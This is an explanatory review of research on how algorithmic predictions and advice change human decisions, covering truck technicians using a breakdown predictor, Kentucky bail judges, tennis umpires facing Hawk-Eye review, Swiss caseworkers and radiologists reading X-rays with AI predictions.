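Suppose q is 10% if the technician waits and 5% if she repairs the truck now. The difference in logs is 0.69. Dividing by 25.4 gives 0.027, which is worth $136 if a breakdown costs $5,000. A $600 repair then has a net cost of $464, and her threshold falls from 12% to 9.3%. A researcher who ignored the future value of a repair would see her repairing trucks at 9.3% and conclude that she acts as if a breakdown costs nearly $6,500.

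This approach assumes technicians know how a truck's condition tends to change, even if they misjudge the risk each condition carries. The researchers couldn't have estimated errors in both beliefs at once.

### Better rankings and higher thresholds

| | Before the tool | With the tool | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of perceived risk | 0.598 | 0.704 | 0.779 |
| Calibration slope | 0.233 | 0.814 | 1 |
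| Average threshold | 9.1% | 11.5% | |
| Standard deviation of thresholds | 7.2 points | 10.2 points | |

With the tool, technicians closed 59% of the gap between their AUC without it and the benchmark, which is the machine-learning model's AUC. The researchers calculated the AUCs using only truck-weeks without a repair, because they can't observe whether a repaired truck would have broken down otherwise. They tested the beliefs technicians held with and without the tool on the same 19,091 truck-weeks, so the improvement can't be due to later breakdowns being easier to predict.

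The researchers estimated technicians' perceived risk from repairs and used breakdowns only to set its average. The trucks that technicians seemed to worry about were often the ones that later failed. Because the method did not guarantee this match, it is good evidence that the estimates reflect something real.

The calibration slope is the increase in the actual log odds of a breakdown when the perceived log odds rise by one. The slopes and the other coefficient in the same regression imply the following breakdown rates.

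| Perceived risk | Actual rate before the tool | Actual rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 6.9% |

Before the tool, a truck that technicians judged ten times as risky as another was less than twice as likely to break down. Technicians could have exaggerated real differences between trucks, or they could have often worried about the wrong trucks. Harris and Yellen find that the second problem explains nearly all of the gap. After adjusting for misjudged trucks, they estimate that the slope relating perceived to actual risk was 0.90 before the tool and 0.98 with it.

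Some of the improvement may be a statistical artifact, because the earlier beliefs were estimated from roughly 480 repairs and the later ones from almost 1,800. Fewer repairs make the estimates noisier, which lowers the AUC and flattens the slope even if technicians' real beliefs were more accurate than estimated.

The average threshold rose by about a quarter. Recorded repair costs rose by about a fifth and workshops were busier, which could account for most or all of the increase.

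Higher thresholds should have reduced repairs, but thresholds also became more variable, which had the opposite effect. For a truck with a perceived risk of 1.4%, the formula gives a 12% chance of repair each week at the earlier average threshold. Raising the threshold to 11.5% lowers the chance to 7%. Adding the greater variation raises it to 14%, because a repair is cheap or convenient in more weeks. This helps to explain why the overall repair rate barely changed.

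A high-severity alert on an average truck indicates a breakdown risk of about 12%, close to the estimated average repair threshold of 11.5%. Technicians who read the alert correctly would therefore repair only about half of such trucks. They actually repaired 36.6%, which is the rate the model would predict if they perceived a risk of about 8%. So technicians may have given the alerts too little weight, but many of their decisions not to repair were probably sensible.

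### How the tool saved money

The researchers then simulated three technicians who all faced the costs of the earlier period. One had the beliefs estimated for technicians without the tool, one had those estimated for technicians with it, and one knew the best available estimate of each truck's risk. Each looked after trucks for 500,000 truck-years.

The technician with the tool cost the company $240 less per truck per year than the one without it. The best-informed technician saved another $43, so the tool achieved 85% ($240 of $283) of the savings possible from better beliefs. These savings assume that a breakdown costs $5,000. At $10,000 they double, giving the upper estimate of $480 for the tool.

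Harris's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, describes an earlier version of the analysis that estimated beliefs with a neural network. In that version, the tool closed 79% of the gap between actual and optimal costs. This is similar to the later result, which is reassuring about the method, although both versions study the same fleet.

All the savings came from repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. For a fleet of 700 trucks, that means about $210,000 less in repair costs and about eight more breakdowns a year. Not all of the $210,000 would appear in the accounts, because the model's repair costs include inconvenience, estimated from technicians' choices.

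Technicians made choices that the best-informed technician would not have made in 4.3% of truck-weeks without the tool and 1.5% with it, or about 2.2 and 0.8 mistakes per truck per year. The remaining mistakes were also less costly. Without the tool, technicians overestimated a truck's risk by ten points or more in 2.2% of truck-weeks, which led them to make expensive repairs that the truck didn't need. Such repairs almost disappeared with the tool.

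Companies that judge these tools by the breakdowns they prevent can miss much of their value. According to Transport Topics' *AI Provides a Predictive Edge for Fleet Maintenance*, the trucking company Knight-Swift uses predictive tools to prevent up to 15 tows a month. A manager can count tows, but nobody records the repairs that a technician considered and decided against.

Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of an alert gave technicians the confidence to leave trucks alone. It isn't obvious that this confidence was justified, because the likelihood ratio of having no high-severity alert is only 0.80 for an average truck. Without such an alert, a technician who wrongly puts a truck's risk at 15% should lower her estimate to about 12%, which may still be high enough to justify a repair.

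The larger effect has at least two possible explanations. One is that a missing alert can be much stronger evidence about a particular fault. Suppose the technician is worried about overheating, and the tool gives an alert before 80% of overheating failures but only rarely at other times. The likelihood ratio of no alert is then about 0.2, and her estimate should fall from 15% to about 3%. The other is that the missing alert gives her cover, which could make her willing to leave the truck alone even if she still thinks it is risky.

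### Where a change in preferences could hide

The model has trouble detecting either cover or a fear of ignoring alerts.

Suppose a technician thinks every truck has a 1.5% risk and learns nothing from the tool. But she is afraid to ignore an alert, so her threshold for repairing a truck with one falls from 12% to 6%, and she repairs more of these trucks. Under the exclusion restriction, signs of engine trouble can't change how bad a breakdown feels. The model therefore keeps her threshold at 12% and estimates that she believes the risk is 7.5%. Trucks with alerts do break down more often, so the AUC of her estimated beliefs goes up even though she is no better informed.

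Similarly, if cover leads a technician to repair fewer trucks without alerts, the change appears in the model as a belief that those trucks are safer. The rise in AUC is therefore evidence that technicians got better at choosing which trucks to repair, but it doesn't prove that they understood the risks better.

Technicians repaired 36.6% of the trucks with high-severity alerts. If they had been very afraid of ignoring warnings, they would probably have repaired more, which is some evidence against fear as the main cause. They responded much less to medium-severity alerts, which were worse predictors. But a manager might be more forgiving when technicians ignore those alerts, so this pattern fits both explanations.

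A general change in caution would show up in the model as a change in costs, because the model fixes technicians' average belief at the true average in both periods. Suppose technicians used to overestimate every truck's risk by 2.4 points and stopped doing so once they had the tool. Their real threshold would have been 11.5% all along, but the model's estimate would rise from 9.1% to 11.5%. The estimate would rise in the same way if their beliefs had been right on average throughout and cover had made them less anxious about breakdowns, or if parts had become scarce.

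The value of $240 per truck leaves out any such general change, because the simulation gives every technician the earlier period's costs. The company gained more than that if technicians had been too cautious and the tool relaxed them, and less if they became too relaxed. By contrast, the model already counts any fear or cover tied to particular alerts as better information.

Private information could also distort the results. Suppose a technician used to listen to engines and talk to drivers, and now mostly reads alerts. The model doesn't include what she learned by listening, so the estimated improvement would reflect her new skill but not the loss of the old one, and would be too large.

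The comparison also spans the pandemic. The earlier period covers only autumn and winter and ends in March 2020, the later one begins a year afterwards, and the study has no comparison fleet without the tool. These problems seriously limit what the study can show about overall repair and breakdown rates. They matter less for the 18-point effect of an alert, because parts shortages should have affected all kinds of trucks, while technicians became more likely to repair trucks with the specific patterns that trigger alerts. The tool very probably caused those extra repairs and, if the exclusion restriction is roughly right, did so mostly by improving technicians' beliefs.

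### Preventive action when the risk is known

In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten showed people the exact chance of failure to test whether technicians with perfect beliefs about risk would choose the right moment to act.

Each of 180 students in China looked after an imaginary machine for 20 rounds. At each stage of a round, the machine earned one unit of money and its chance of failing rose by a random amount. The student saw the current risk at every stage and chose whether to wait or pay one unit for a preventive repair, which ended the round. A failure also ended the round and cost 4, 6 or 10 units, depending on the student's group.

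Let b be the income from one stage, a the cost of prevention, A the loss from a failure and p the risk. Waiting one more stage earns b if the machine survives and costs an extra A − a if it fails, so the student should act when p × (A − a) is greater than (1 − p) × b. The threshold is

b / (A + b − a).

When a and b both equal one, this is 1/A. A larger loss should make people act at a lower risk. How fast the risk is rising shouldn't matter, because the student can decide again at the next stage.

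| Loss from a failure | Largest rise in risk per stage | Best threshold | Students' average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 10% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 5 points | 17% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 5 points | 25% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 10 points | 25% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 15 points | 25% | 27.4% |

The students did almost the opposite. Their thresholds hardly responded to the size of the loss but rose sharply when the machine wore out faster. When a failure cost 10 units, they waited too long, and 40% of rounds ended in failure, compared with 18% under the best rule. When a failure cost 4 units and the risk rose slowly, they acted too early. They had fewer failures than under the best rule (54% compared with 72%) but earned less money.

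Tan and Basten attribute both results to the number of stages a student had already waited. The risk at which students acted fell over the first four to six stages and then rose. To check whether waiting itself mattered, they ran another experiment with the risk fixed at 10%. When the loss was 4 or 6 units, the best choice was never to pay for prevention. Yet students paid in 119 of 500 rounds with a loss of 4 and in 157 of 480 rounds with a loss of 6, most often after several stages of waiting.

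Of the four explanations tested separately, anticipated regret fit the data best. People who act expect to regret the income they might have earned, and people who wait expect to regret a failure they could have prevented. Adding loss aversion and distorted probabilities improved the fit further. Regret and loss aversion are preferences, but a distorted probability is harder to classify because the person knows the right number and doesn't take it at face value. Some students in the constant-risk experiment may also have mistakenly believed that a failure was overdue, despite the number on the screen.

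Students playing for small sums may not behave like technicians, but 39 researchers and practitioners at a maintenance workshop showed a similar pattern when they played the original game. Their decisions varied significantly with how fast the machine wore out but not with the size of the loss. With only seven or eight unpaid players per group, though, a moderate effect of loss size could easily have been missed.

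These results are a problem for the truck model, in which a technician correctly weighs the costs of a repair and a breakdown and correctly looks ahead. In the model, perceived risk can depend partly on the time since a truck's last repair. If a technician becomes more anxious to act simply because she has waited a long time, her anxiety will appear in the model as a belief that the truck has become more dangerous.

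The experiment also suggests that a company could change when repairs happen by changing how often it asks for a decision, even if the risk information stays the same. Tan and Basten expect frequent prompts to cause premature repairs and infrequent ones to cause late repairs, so they recommend a frequency in between.

### Why maintenance staff reject advice

In many companies the difficulty comes earlier, because maintenance staff won't use the predictions at all. Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, reviewed research on how people accept new systems at work and interviewed six experts about how well it applied to maintenance. They identified four things that help:

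- trust between the person deciding and the model or its maker
- control over the decision
- enough time and attention to use the advice
- a sensible division of decisions within the organisation.

Trust, workload and control affect different parts of the decision. A technician who doesn't trust the model will give its alerts a low likelihood ratio, and one who is too busy may never open them. Both are failures to update beliefs. Control is closer to a preference, since a technician may resent an instruction she believes is correct. How decisions are divided determines who bears the consequences of each mistake. If a planner orders the repairs but a technician takes the blame for breakdowns, the two will want different risk thresholds for repair even if they agree about the risk.

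Six interviews can suggest causes but can't show how much each one matters. *Behavioral Maintenance Management* (Van Oudenhoven, 2025) describes further interviews at two companies about why staff accept or reject advice. It also describes experiments that vary how much control people have and how the system presents its advice, and that measure the quality of decisions as well as acceptance. Both measures are necessary because a technician in the truck fleet who accepted every high-severity alert would have repaired many trucks that were cheaper to leave on the road.

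## Evidence on changed preferences from courts, experiments and tennis

When the trucking company bought its breakdown predictor, technicians gained new information and a new reason to fear blame at the same time, so we can't tell from their repairs how much each one mattered. Kentucky judges got the two at different times. They were already hearing defendants' risk levels when a June 2011 law began advising them how to respond to those levels.

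### Advice about a known risk

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The law left the risk scoring unchanged but recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges had to give a reason if they set money bail against the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

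The law called for a big change. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, while the law covered scores below 14.

A judge who knows that a defendant is at moderate risk can work out what the law recommends, because the recommendation depends only on the risk level. Hearing the recommendation gives her no further evidence about the defendant, so if recommendations affect only beliefs, the law should not have changed judges' decisions.

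The prediction is different if a recommendation changes how bad a mistake is for the judge. Suppose that demanding money bail gives her an expected loss of 1, because the defendant may stay in jail needlessly. Releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime gives her a loss of 4, mostly in damage to her reputation. She releases defendants without money bail when she puts the risk below 1/4, or 25%. If the legislature takes a quarter of the blame, that loss falls from 4 to 3 and her threshold rises to 33%. She then releases a defendant with a 30% risk whom she would previously have asked for money, although her estimate of the risk is the same. Her decisions about high-risk defendants should not change, because she would still take all the blame for releasing them.

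Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, counting only the first bail decision in each. Albright left out many minor offences for the whole period because, under the same law, police were to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of defendants.

In a difference-in-differences comparison, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. The starting rate was 31%, so judges became about 50% more likely to grant it. The increase appeared at every score the law covered. It was 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0, from a rate of 60%, and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13, from a rate of 18%. An earlier version of the study, from March 2024, gave a range of 10 to 15 points.

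The other comparison covers only defendants close to a cut-off between risk levels. Before the law, judges were already more lenient with defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, partly because the judges heard a milder label and partly because fewer of these defendants had felony convictions. Both reasons still applied after the law, so any growth in the leniency gap should come from the advice.

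| Cut-off | What differs on the two sides | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | The label and, after the law, the advice | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | The label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

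Some of that increase may still come from information, because the law also required every judge to consider the risk level. Previously this had been optional. Albright uses the second row of the table to estimate how often judges had been considering it. If the label mattered equally whenever they heard it, they had been hearing it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases. The effect of the advice at the upper cut-off is then

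6.2 − 0.2 × (effect of the label).

The label's effect can be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, so the advice accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%. The estimated increase for these defendants was 50% in the March 2024 version and 40% in a November 2024 version.

The 80% figure is uncertain because the 2.0-point growth behind it is not statistically significant and the pre-law data cover less than three months. If judges had been hearing the label in only half of cases, its effect could be as large as 13 points, and hearing it in the other half could explain all 6.2 points.

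Albright's other check is more persuasive. It uses defendants charged with misdemeanours who scored zero, meaning they had no pending cases, convictions or missed hearings. A judge can tell that such a person is low-risk without hearing the label, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%.

The number of people who left jail changed much less. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The release rate also counts people who paid their bail, and some of the defendants whom judges excused from paying would presumably have paid anyway.

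### Different judges, different responses

The March 2024 version also reports that the advice helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, which widened the racial gap in release without money bail. This happened mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the advice.

Albright suggests that the advice gives judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. It's also possible that those judges trusted the risk score less or disagreed more strongly with the legislature. The finding shows that the same advice can affect people very differently, but not which of these explanations is right.

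### Was it cover?

Cover fits the Kentucky results well, but at least three other explanations could produce them too.

The risk labels gave no probabilities, so judges might have inferred from the advice that the defendants it covered were less risky than they had thought. This is less plausible for people with a score of zero charged with a misdemeanour, because judges already released two-thirds of them.

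Judges may also have followed the advice because the legislature had told them what it expected. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers should decide how much risk the public accepts would release more people even if nobody could blame her. In the threshold model, this motive looks the same as cover from blame, because both make her less reluctant to release people. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, though a judge could say that either to avoid blame or because she was reluctantly doing her duty.

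Judges may instead have wanted to avoid the effort of giving a reason. A reason took only a few words, but the whole decision took only a few minutes. This effort is the same for every defendant, whereas cover is more useful when the defendant is more likely to cause trouble. The rise was slightly larger at a score of 0 than at 13, which fits the effort explanation better. But this is weak evidence, because judges may have been undecided about different numbers of defendants in the two groups.

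Elections provide a better test because they change how closely the public watches a judge, but not her legal duties or the effort of giving a reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This supports the idea that judges respond to blame. But voters might punish a judge for releasing a dangerous defendant even if no algorithm had recommended detention, so the recommendation may not be responsible for all of the change.

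Evidence from other legal settings is harder to interpret. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines changed the sentences judges gave. A miscalculated recommendation contains no useful information, but a judge who doesn't notice the mistake may think it does. Albright also cites a 2024 paper by David Hausman, who found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

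### When a risk score changes how people use risk

Showing someone a risk score may also change how much they care about risk. A judge must weigh the chance of a missed hearing against a defendant's liberty, and a loan officer in a public programme must weigh the chance of default against how much the loan would help. A tool that displays only the risk might make the other aim easier to forget.

Earlier experiments could not test this properly. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a rich one. The assessment might have changed how risky the judges thought the defendant was or how much importance they gave to risk, but the researchers looked only at the sentences.

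Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated belief updating from preference change. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for an experiment on pretrial release and government loans for home improvements. They treated each decision as having two stages, in which the person first estimates the risk and then weighs it against other considerations. This let them compare how often people detained a defendant or refused a loan at the same perceived risk, with and without the risk assessment tool.

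The tool made people's predictions more accurate, but it also changed what they did at a given perceived risk.

- In the pretrial setting, decisions became more sensitive to risk, so an increase in perceived risk raised the chance of detention by more than it did without the tool. This increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.
- In the loan setting, people became more likely to refuse an applicant at every level of perceived risk. This reduced the amount of aid by 8.3%.

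Green and Chen conclude that the tool changed how people balanced risk against other aims. The participants were members of the public making simulated decisions, so the effect may differ in size for professionals. The pretrial result also may not show a change in preferences at all.

### Could less noise explain the steeper response?

A person's stated estimate is an imperfect measure of the estimate she acts on. She may round it, answer carelessly or change her mind a moment later. If the tool makes her answers more precise, her decisions will seem to depend more on risk even if her preferences stay the same.

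Suppose a participant always detains defendants when she puts their risk above 40%. Without the tool, the estimate she acts on is equally likely to be 20 points above or 20 points below the one she reports. With the tool, the difference is only five points.

| | She reports 30% | She reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Acts on 10% or 50%, so detains half | Acts on 30% or 70%, so detains half |
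| With the tool | Acts on 25% or 35%, so detains none | Acts on 45% or 55%, so detains all |

Without the tool, her decisions seem unrelated to the risk she reports. They depend entirely on that risk when she has the tool, even though her threshold is 40% in both cases. Real differences would be less extreme, but a steeper response alone is not enough to show that people have started to care more about risk.

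Noise in the decisions themselves would have a similar effect. A person who is unsure how to use her own rough guess may decide partly on impulse, and seeing a number may make her more consistent.

Less noise is a poor explanation for the loan result, because it would make people refuse more high-risk applicants and fewer low-risk ones, as in the table. The participants refused more applicants at every risk level, which looks much more like a lower threshold for refusing a loan. A systematic error in the risk estimates they reported could still explain it, though. For example, a participant might see the tool display 20% and report that figure while privately believing 30%. She would then seem unusually cautious for someone who thinks the risk is 20%.

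Researchers could check for noise by asking for the same estimate twice and comparing the answers. They could also tell all participants the exact probability and vary only whether it appears as the output of a risk assessment. Any difference in decisions would then be hard to attribute to beliefs.

### Tennis umpires who can be overruled

In professional tennis, umpires make their decision before they see the machine's output. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call that a ball was in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, then shows on a large screen where the ball landed and overturns the call if it was wrong. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm.

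Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before challenges began, so they could identify mistakes in both periods, including unchallenged ones. They reconstructed the umpires' original calls from Hawk-Eye's data, challenge records and match video.

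Once players could challenge calls, umpires called more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The threshold rule explains how review could have this effect. An umpire should call a ball out when she thinks the chance it was out is above c_out / (c_in + c_out), where c_out and c_in measure how much she minds mistaken "out" and "in" calls. If both are 1, the threshold is 50%. If review raises both to 2, the threshold stays at 50%, though she has more reason to concentrate. But if review raises only c_out, to 1.5, the threshold rises to 60%, so she calls a ball in when she thinks there is a 55% chance it was out.

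Umpires have good reason to dread a mistaken "out" call more than a mistaken "in" call. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the challenger normally wins it. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

For balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. If umpires minded every reversal equally, this difference should have made them more reluctant to call balls in, but they became more willing to do so. If the two mistakes felt equally bad before review, a reversed "out" call would have to feel at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call to produce that shift.

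Umpires also adjusted during matches. After a reversal, they tended to avoid repeating the mistake on later close balls, especially when they had wrongly called a ball out. Later "in" calls were 11.5 percentage points more likely after a reversal than after a challenge that confirmed an "out" call. This comparison is useful because both kinds of challenge draw attention to the umpire.

### How firm is the tennis result?

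The tournaments with review were not all the same as those without it, and most of those without it took place earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). A senior official told them that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in, and that their training and assessment had not changed substantially. The shift is probably a response to review, but its size is uncertain.

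Umpires might also have learned from the replays. Before review was introduced, they called only 42.8% of balls "in" when the ball landed within 20 mm of the line, and research on vision suggests that people tend to see close balls as out. An umpire who discovered this bias would call more balls in, even if she minded each kind of mistake as much as before. Such learning should reduce mistakes overall, but among the closest balls, mistaken "in" calls rose about twice as much as mistaken "out" calls fell. For serves in this range, the overall mistake rate rose by 7.3 points.

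Umpires seem to have done slightly better on balls further from the line. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, although the change could be due to chance. There is no sign that umpires became careless because they expected the machine to correct them.

The conclusions in the November 2026 version are more cautious than those in the study's earlier versions. Albright summarises the 2024 version, *AI oversight and human mistakes*, as showing that mistakes are worse for people when AI can publicly overrule them. Almog and colleagues now emphasise the change in the mix of mistakes, and say they can't separate the effect of embarrassment from the effects of learning, supervisors' pressure or a wish to avoid disputes. They also can't tell whether umpires would have reacted differently to human reviewers.

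They also calculate how much review is worth. For every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line, umpires made about 13.9 mistakes before review. Challenges would have reduced this to 10.2 if umpires had kept calling as before, but because they changed their calls, only 9.0 mistakes remained. If all mistakes are equally bad and correcting them has no drawbacks, the umpires' response makes review about 32% more valuable. But if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the response makes review less valuable.

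Tennis is therefore good evidence that a machine can change people's decisions without giving them any information about the case in front of them, but weaker evidence about how people respond to advice. An umpire doesn't know what Hawk-Eye will show, so she can't protect herself by agreeing with it. She can only try to be right or favor the mistake that will cause less trouble. A technician who has seen an alert can avoid the penalty for ignoring it by repairing the truck, and the alert also gives her information about the risk, so we can't use the 8.6 points to predict how she would respond.

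### Caseworkers and a visible benchmark

Supervisors can also use a prediction to judge how hard a case should have been, and may blame the decision maker accordingly. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied this possibility in public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each new job seeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could give more help to those at risk of a long spell.

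The experiment covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers from October 2013 to February 2014. After the first meeting with each job seeker, the caseworker recorded an estimate of how long that person would be unemployed. The system then showed the caseworker the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the cases. Each caseworker had some cases with a prediction and some without, so differences between caseworkers can't explain the results.

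Caseworkers did the opposite of what the policy intended. Seeing a prediction of 90 days or less made them about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Longer predictions had almost no effect. Job seekers with short predictions were also about seven percentage points more likely to find work within three months, and their later earnings were no lower.

Belief updating would normally have the opposite effect, because a prediction of short unemployment means a lower risk of long-term unemployment and should make an early meeting seem less necessary. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly, which suggests they did not think meetings do more good for people with strong prospects.

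Arni and Körtner explain the result through blame. Supervisors track how quickly job seekers find work and discuss the figures with caseworkers. If someone is unemployed for a year and there was no prediction, the caseworker can say that it was a difficult case. That excuse is much weaker if the algorithm predicted 60 days. A short prediction therefore exposes caseworkers to more blame, whereas the advice in Kentucky protected judges from it.

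In their model, a caseworker avoids blame if the job seeker finds work within a benchmark time, which is proportional to the prediction. If the benchmark equals the prediction, she must shorten the expected spell by a share of at least

1 − prediction / her own estimate.

If the algorithm predicts a spell of 80 days and the caseworker estimates 100, she must shorten it by 20% to meet the benchmark, which may be worth trying. If she estimates 300 days, she must shorten it by 73%, which may seem hopeless. If the algorithm predicts 200 days and she estimates 100, she expects to meet the benchmark anyway. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the algorithm's prediction and the caseworker's estimate are both short.

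The next table shows how much seeing the prediction changed the chance of a second meeting within 30 days, calculated from Arni and Körtner's estimates.

| Caseworker's own estimate | Prediction up to 90 days | Prediction 91–180 days | Prediction over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 points | +5.5 points | −3.6 points |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 points | −7.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Over 180 days | +5.9 points | −2.2 points | +0.4 points |

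The largest increase is where the model predicts it, but the model doesn't explain the fall of 7.0 points in the middle of the table, since blame should only increase effort. Caseworkers may have taken time from these cases to hold meetings elsewhere. If they also took time from people in the comparison group, the experiment overstates how many meetings the predictions added.

The algorithm was very inaccurate, which helps the argument. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. A caseworker who knew this would have had little reason to change her beliefs, but she could still have worried about how a supervisor would interpret the prediction. Caseworkers' estimates about three months later differed only modestly between cases with and without a prediction. However, caseworkers gave both an initial and a later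 estimate for only 37% of job seekers, and by the later one they had learned a lot about each person in other ways.

The explanation involving supervisors is a conjecture. Arni and Körtner built the model to account for the results, and it assumes that supervisors look at the predictions when they judge caseworkers. The experiment varied what caseworkers saw but not what supervisors saw. A caseworker might also have held more meetings because a short prediction encouraged her to think a little more help would be enough.

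### What each design rules out

| Study | Main strength of the design | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | The method of scoring risk stayed the same when the advice arrived | New information about individual defendants as the whole cause | Duty, the effort of giving a reason, or a new view of risk in general |
| Green and Chen | Perceived risk is separate from the decision | Better predictions as the only reason decisions changed | Noisy or biased reports of perceived risk, especially in the pretrial setting |
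| Almog and colleagues | Umpires get no information from the machine before a call | Advice about the ball in question as a cause | Learning from replays, and differences between tournaments |
| Arni and Körtner | Chance determined which predictions caseworkers saw, after they had recorded their own estimates | Differences between job seekers, or an existing preference for easy cases | Whether supervisors matter, and whether a short prediction makes help seem more useful |

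None of these studies varies blame separately from other factors. An employer could do so by showing caseworkers every prediction and choosing at random which predictions their supervisors can also see. Caseworkers would learn nothing about a job seeker from whether the supervisor can see the prediction, so if they treated the two groups of job seekers differently, fear of blame would be the most likely reason.

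## When people give predictions too little or too much weight

A technician who leaves a truck alone after an alert may be right if she has information the tool lacks or the repair is unusually expensive. An alert that is only 1.5 times as common before breakdowns as at other times raises an average truck's risk from 1.4% to 2.1%, which may still be too low to justify a repair. Ignoring an alert is a mistake only if the risk, given everything she could reasonably know, is above the threshold that fits the company's costs.

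The override rate, the share of predictions that people go against, doesn't show whether their decisions are good. Suppose 100 trucks have alerts. The true risk of a breakdown is 24% for 40 of them and 4% for the other 60. A repair costs $600 and a breakdown costs $5,000. If three technicians each repair 40 trucks and ignore 60 alerts, they all have an override rate of 60%, even if they repair different trucks.

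| Trucks she repairs | Cost of repairs | Cost of breakdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 riskiest | $24,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 40 at random | $24,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |
| 40 of the safest | $24,000 | $52,000 | $76,000 |

Following every alert would cost $60,000. The first technician's overrides therefore save the company $24,000, while the third technician's overrides cost it $16,000, although both have an override rate of 60%. To judge overrides, a researcher needs to know what people would have thought without the prediction and what the right answer was, and experiments can provide both.

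### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget their earlier answers. In the third, the other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions let the researchers compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without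 the AI.

For each possible condition, the radiologist used a slider to report the probability that the patient had it. Unless she had ruled the condition out, she then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reported probability measures her belief, while the recommendation also depends on her action threshold. Some radiologists could earn a bonus for accurate probabilities, but the bonus did not significantly change their accuracy.

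Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Their main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But when the researchers instead used the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists.

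Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their estimates were about 23 percentage points away from the specialists' verdict with or without the AI, and the radiologists took about 4% longer with it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

### Why the average effect was zero

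Radiologists were more accurate with the AI's prediction when it put the probability of a condition below 20%, but less accurate when it was nearer the middle of the scale. Seeing a prediction can't make people less accurate on average if they understand it correctly, so the radiologists must have been misreading these mid-scale predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues used Grether's rule to estimate how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own estimate. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 on the AI's prediction and 0.87 on the radiologist's own estimate. The correct weight for each is 1. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

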